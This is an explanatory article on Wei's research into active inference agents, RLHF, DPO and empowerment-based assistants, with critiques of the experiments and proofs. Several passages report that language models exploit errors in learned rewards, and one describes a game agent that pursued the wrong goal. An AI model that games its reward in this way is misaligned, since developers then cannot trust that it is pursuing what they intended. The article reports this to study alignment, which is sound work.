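Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested different ways of specifying preferences, a question they said had received hardly any attention in the ten years since EFE first appeared. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one, and had to learn what their actions did. Some had "hard" goals, with nearly all the preferred probability on one square, and others had "soft" goals that spread it over several. Half also had an intermediate goal for each step. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

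All ten agents with hard intermediate goals reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft intermediate goals learned more slowly and sometimes failed later. Without intermediate goals, agents of both kinds were less reliable, and softness made little difference. Agents with soft goals were at the final square 15% of the time, compared with 14.2% for those with hard goals.

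The agents with intermediate goals settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. The agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six shortest routes, which Torresan and colleagues think might help if something blocked the way, though they didn't test this. The experiment doesn't check Wei's theorem, because the grid had no hidden states. It does show that much of the agents' success came from the designer telling them where to be at each step, which would be hard to do in a world the designer doesn't understand.

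### Does active inference add anything?

A sceptic could accept all of this and conclude that active inference adds little to reinforcement learning, because a designer can turn rewards into preferences and back, and can give a reinforcement learning agent an information bonus if it needs to explore more. Wei describes existing methods that do something similar. In *active sensing*, for instance, an agent earns reward for having a more certain belief. It plans with future observations in mind, and this reward makes it less likely to be distracted by the prospect of learning more.

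One reply is that the Bayes-optimal policy usually takes too much computation to find, so an approximation that takes less would be valuable. Open-loop planning takes less because the agent doesn't have to consider every observation it might make. But Wei notes that calculating the information gain can also take a lot of computation, so the total isn't guaranteed to be lower.

Another reply is that reward maximisation is the wrong standard. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open as well as pursuing reward, and active inference may describe this behaviour well. Wei similarly suggests that an optimal agent could be one that gains the most information or reaches the widest range of states. This is a good reason to use active inference for an agent that is supposed to explore, such as a robot mapping a building. But it doesn't show that active inference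 is a better way to earn reward, because exploring is a different goal.

Experimental results are mixed. Da Costa and colleagues list studies in which active inference often, but not always, matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* (2024) reports much worse behaviour in agents that use neural networks to approximate EFE. In simulation, the information term could make an agent lose information, and an agent minimising EFE failed to explore its environment. The problem may lie in the approximation rather than in EFE itself, but a large system would need some approximation.

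Wei also co-wrote one of the more informative tests, *AXIOM*, the paper on the game-playing system. Wei is ninth of its fourteen authors, and the author list doesn't show who did what. Apart from the Volvo paper, it is the only later VERSES paper that clearly carries Wei's name. *Active Inference Research*, VERSES's list of its work, puts *AXIOM* first and omits Wei's 2024 paper.

AXIOM chooses its actions by minimising EFE, and its information bonus rewards it for learning how objects in the game interact. The researchers ran a version without the bonus ten times on each of ten games. That version had the higher average score in eight games, although several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In Cross, it scored −7 and the full system −68. The bonus helped in Bounce, where the full system scored 27 and the other version 8. The researchers explain that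 the bonus can draw the agent towards informative situations in which it loses points, which is the distraction Wei had warned about.

The experiment doesn't directly test Wei's theorem, because AXIOM had to learn the rules of each game and Wei's agents already know them. Exploration also gives up some early reward for later gains, and 10,000 steps may have been too few to make up the loss. Still, AXIOM without the bonus had a higher average score than both deep reinforcement learning baselines in nine of the ten games, while the full system did so in six. Its advantage over them seems to come mainly from modelling the world as a set of objects, which a reward maximiser could also do.

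## Wei's public views on reward, human feedback and alignment

The designer of an active inference agent chooses which observations the agent should prefer. Chatbot developers can't easily do the same, because nobody knows how to write down a rule for a good answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, infer a reward function from the choices, and train a language model to score well on it. Between May 2023 and April 2025, Wei wrote four essays about what this procedure achieves and how the inferred goal can go wrong.

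### What a comparison reveals

The first essay, which ran-weii dates to May 27, 2023, is titled "Bayesian Theory of Mind for RLHF: Towards Richer Human Models for Alignment". Bayesian theory of mind treats what people do as evidence of both what they believe and what they want. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Wei, 2023), a workshop paper with several co-authors, used the term for estimating an expert's reward function and dynamics model together.

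RLHF usually relies on a simpler picture of the human. It assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The usual formula weights each response by exp(R), where R is its reward, so a person picks response A over response B 73% of the time if A's reward is one point higher. In 2024, Wei described an alternative from a post written around the time DPO appeared, almost certainly the May essay. The alternative replaces exp(R) with the response's probability in the person's ideal distribution of answers. If the person would like to see A 60% of the time and B 20% of the time, they pick A over B 75% of the time. The usual formula is a special case because a developer can turn rewards into probabilities, as Wei later did with preference distributions. Wei suggested that mixtures of such distributions could represent groups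 of people who want different things.

Neither formula includes what the person believes about the model they are judging. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people's beliefs about what the agent can do also affect which behaviour they prefer. Someone watching a clip of a robot car heading for a narrow gap may approve if they think it can get through, and object if they don't. A reward function inferred from their approval could mistake confidence in the car for a liking for narrow gaps. The same problem arose with the reckless and the mistaken driver, but here the person judging holds the mistaken beliefs.

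### What RLHF is for

Before RLHF, developers normally use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce answers that people have written. In a January 2024 essay, Wei asked why developers don't stop after this step if it works well. Wei reposted the essay on February 3 as *Why do we need RLHF?* (2024) on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and asked for feedback.

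The reinforcement learning step looks for a policy π that does well on this objective:

maximise over π: the average of R(x, y) − β KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and π_ref is the model before this step. R is the reward function inferred from comparisons. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

Wei's first reason for this extra work is *exposure bias*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. During supervised fine-tuning, that text comes from a person, but in use the model writes it itself, so an early mistake can put the model in a situation its training never covered.

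In imitation learning, a known result limits how far such errors can build up. Suppose a learner has an error rate ε of 1% on its training data and acts for T = 100 steps. In the worst case, its total error grows with T²ε, which is 100 here, or one mistake at every step. If a teacher also shows the learner what to do in the situations its own actions lead to, the total grows with Tε, which is 1. The limit of 100 is loose, but a learner that had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovered would still make about 37 mistakes on average.

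Wei notes that language models rarely go off course completely, as a simulated car can, and that they may be able to correct themselves. More often they get stuck repeating a phrase, and researchers don't agree on why.

The second reason is that a model may be able to do better than the people who wrote its examples. Wei compares three methods on both counts:

| Method | What people provide | Can correct exposure bias? | Can outperform the examples? |
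|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | No | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Example answers | Yes | No |
| RLHF | Comparisons of answers | Yes | Yes |

Inverse reinforcement learning corrects exposure bias because it samples the learner's own behaviour and lowers the reward wherever that behaviour departs from the expert's. RLHF also trains the model on its own responses, but this helps only if the reward function scores them correctly. RLHF can improve on the example answers because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

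Wei doubted that the second benefit was large in practice. To outperform its examples, a model needs an accurate reward function and examples with room for improvement. Wei thought an accurate reward function unlikely, because models are known to exploit errors in a learned reward, and pointed out that companies work hard to make their examples good. In a figure from Meta's paper on its Llama 2 models, the fine-tuned model already earned rewards close to those of the models trained with RLHF. Wei therefore conjectured that much of RLHF's gain may come from correcting exposure bias.

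The Llama 2 figure is weak evidence for this. It suggests that RLHF had little left to add, but it doesn't show which of the two benefits supplied the rest, and the scores come from the kind of learned reward that Wei distrusts. The essay cites better evidence from Agarwal and colleagues, who trained a small model to imitate a large one. Practising on its own outputs made the small model better at following instructions than supervised fine-tuning did. This suggests that exposure bias is a real problem, but it doesn't show how much of RLHF's improvement comes from fixing it.

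*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) had already argued that RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning because errors compound less, which is also why inverse reinforcement learning beats copying an expert's actions. Wei's contribution was to ask whether this might explain most of RLHF's advantage. The conjecture concerns training on human comparisons, so it doesn't apply to mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers, where a model can earn reward for a correct solution that nobody has shown it.

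If exposure bias is the main problem, inverse reinforcement learning looks like a natural replacement for supervised fine-tuning. Wei thought it might also be harder to exploit, since it keeps revising the reward as the model changes. But each revision requires new samples from the model, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large, whereas RLHF can train its reward model once and reuse it.

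### DPO and the response nobody compared

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy for the RLHF objective has a known form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β)

Turned around, this gives the reward as β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it drops out when they are compared. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on people's choices:

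maximise over π: the average of log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Here y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

In February 2024, Wei showed that DPO learns its implicit reward from the same signal that trains an RLHF reward model. Both also have the same blind spot. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt, and people have compared only two of them. The last two columns show the direction and relative size of the change in each response's reward after one training step:

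| Response | Current probability | Imitating the preferred response | Learning from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Unseen | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Inverse reinforcement learning works like the imitation column. To make the preferred response more probable, it has to lower the reward of the alternatives, including the unseen response, whose reward falls in proportion to its probability of 0.2. A comparison raises the probability of one response relative to another, and the effect on the unseen response cancels out because it is the same for both.

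The unseen response can even become more likely, although nobody has judged it. Suppose the policy had started with probabilities of 0.1 for the preferred response, 0.7 for the rejected one and 0.2 for the unseen one. With β = 1, raising the preferred response's reward by one point and lowering the rejected one's by one point would increase the unseen response's probability to 0.27.

In a real neural network, the reward for an unseen response would probably change too, because similar responses share parameters. That change would come from how the network generalises rather than from anyone's judgement of the response. Wei therefore thinks that training an RLHF model on its own outputs doesn't guarantee that it will behave well. The comparisons usually involve responses from the starting model, so the reward is least reliable for the new kinds of response the model discovers during training.

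Wei saw two ways to deal with this. The first is conservatism, for example training several reward models and distrusting a response when their scores for it disagree. At worst, the policy would then imitate the preferred responses in the data and avoid the rejected ones, so the preferred responses need to be good. This resembles Wei's robust method for inverse reinforcement learning, which also keeps the learner close to what the data cover.

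The second is to keep asking people about the model's latest responses. Wei considered this more important than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. Wei sees learning from human feedback as fundamentally *active learning*, in which the learner's progress depends on getting answers to the right questions. Developers were already moving this way with iterative DPO, which alternates between training and collecting new comparisons.

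Later theory supports another of Wei's suspicions, that a separate reward model may need less data. Wei reasoned that the starting model already makes sensible answers likely, so the reward model only has to learn what is left, which may be simple. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) constructed a case in which only k of a response's d features affect its true reward. After n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while the reward model's can be as low as about √(k log d / n). With 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 20,000 comparisons, that gives 0.5 for DPO and 0.07 for the reward model, ignoring constants. With more than about a million comparisons, these formulas no longer favour the reward model, so its advantage is mainly when data is scarce.

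The same paper gives less support to the idea that the choice of algorithm stops mattering once people give feedback on new responses. Shi and colleagues found that, with unlimited data, RLHF and DPO do equally well if the reward model and the language model can both represent the right solution. DPO can do better if only the reward model is too limited, while RLHF can do better if only the language model is. In some of the latter cases, even online DPO, which uses comparisons of new responses, can't match RLHF. Online DPO can beat both methods when the two models have matching limitations. Wei was right to stress which responses people compare, but developers still have to consider what each model can learn.

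### An assistant that doesn't infer a reward

In April 2025, Wei considered whether an assistant could be useful without inferring a reward. The standard approach is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows. The AI updates its belief about the person's reward function by watching what they do. Wei's example is a person on a grid, surrounded by blocks that a robotic crane can move. If the person wants to reach the far corner, they can push towards it to show the crane which way they want to go. If they are happy where they are, the crane can leave the blocks alone.

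The alternative is to maximise the person's *empowerment*, which measures how strongly their actions determine what happens next. More precisely, it is the mutual information between the person's action a and a later state s⁺, given the current state s:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = H(s⁺ | s) − H(s⁺ | s, a)

H measures uncertainty, so empowerment is the amount by which knowing the person's action reduces uncertainty about the future. For example, a person in a room might be equally likely to try any of four doors, each leading to a different place. Empowerment is zero if all the doors are locked, because the action makes no difference, and 1.39 nats if they are all unlocked. An assistant that maximises empowerment would unlock the doors without first working out where the person wants to go.

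Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a way to estimate this quantity over many time steps. Their assistant did better than earlier methods on synthetic tests, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also stated a theorem connecting empowerment to what the person wants:

√E ≤ (β / e) J

E is total empowerment over time, with later steps counting for less. J is the person's average total reward, e is about 2.718, and β here measures how reliably the person chooses actions that earn more reward. The theorem requires a long enough planning horizon, and assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that the possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states.

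Wei was enthusiastic about the result and took it to mean that maximising empowerment maximises the person's reward. That conclusion is too strong even if the theorem is correct, because the theorem only guarantees a minimum reward. Raising that minimum from 2 to 4 does not increase the reward of someone who already gets 10.

Wei's appendix raises a more basic problem. As Wei reconstructs the proof, it first shows that the mutual information between the person's reward function and their actions is at most (β/e)². It then multiplies β/e, inside the square, by an expected difference in reward that is at most 1, and treats the result as another upper limit. But a factor below 1 makes the limit smaller, and the smaller limit needs its own proof. For example, if β = e and the factor is 0.5, the limit drops from 1 to 0.25, so a mutual information of 0.6 would satisfy the first limit but not the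 second.

Wei also worried that the total reward could exceed 1. The theorem seems to prevent this by scaling rewards down by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, though the scaling doesn't fix the problem with the multiplication.

Wei concluded that the result does hold for a person who gets a reward of 1 for reaching a particular goal, as long as the assistant's help makes the goal reachable. That would still be useful, but the theorem covers a different case. If reward functions are spread evenly over all the ways of dividing a fixed total among the states, almost no one's reward function puts the whole total on one state.

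The spread of goals matters for the method as well as the proof. If the person in the room always tries the north door, their choice contains no information, so the empowerment of that choice is zero whether the door is locked or open. The assistant might still unlock the door to give the person more choices later, but it gets no credit for letting them do what they obviously want to do now.

Wei also questioned how far the method avoids modelling people. To estimate the effect of someone's actions, an assistant must learn something about how they act. Training may store that knowledge in the assistant's policy instead of in an explicit reward function. Wei saw two interpretations of what the assistant does. It might try to find out the person's goal quickly, which doesn't by itself help them reach it, much as an active inference agent can gather information at the expense of its task. Or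 it might steer the person towards states valuable to them. Wei leaned towards the second interpretation, because the part of the proof behind it arguably has the strongest effect on the assistant's behaviour.

### Safety, risk and governance

These essays treat alignment mostly as a technical problem of learning the right goal and not exploiting errors in it. The public record contains no statement by Wei on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it. The closest is Wei's remark at the end of the DPO essay that how to combine people's conflicting preferences is more a question for stakeholders than for algorithm designers.

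Wei has also commented on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety. In one comment, Wei wrote that the evidence connecting transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, with Bayesian inference is very solid. Wei's main question there was what a "state" would be in language. A car's state might be its position and speed, but the equivalent in a conversation is much less clear.

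Another comment responds to *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post arguing that reward selects a model's parameters during training and is not something the model receives or necessarily wants. The post's main example is an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. The reward had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, so it couldn't determine which the agent would learn.

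Wei found this way of looking at reward striking and compared it with active inference, where the policy is part of the agent's own model and may or may not come from a reward. According to Wei, researchers in that field had not settled how real agents acquire their policies. Wei was still thinking about what this meant for safety and alignment, and asked other readers for their thoughts.
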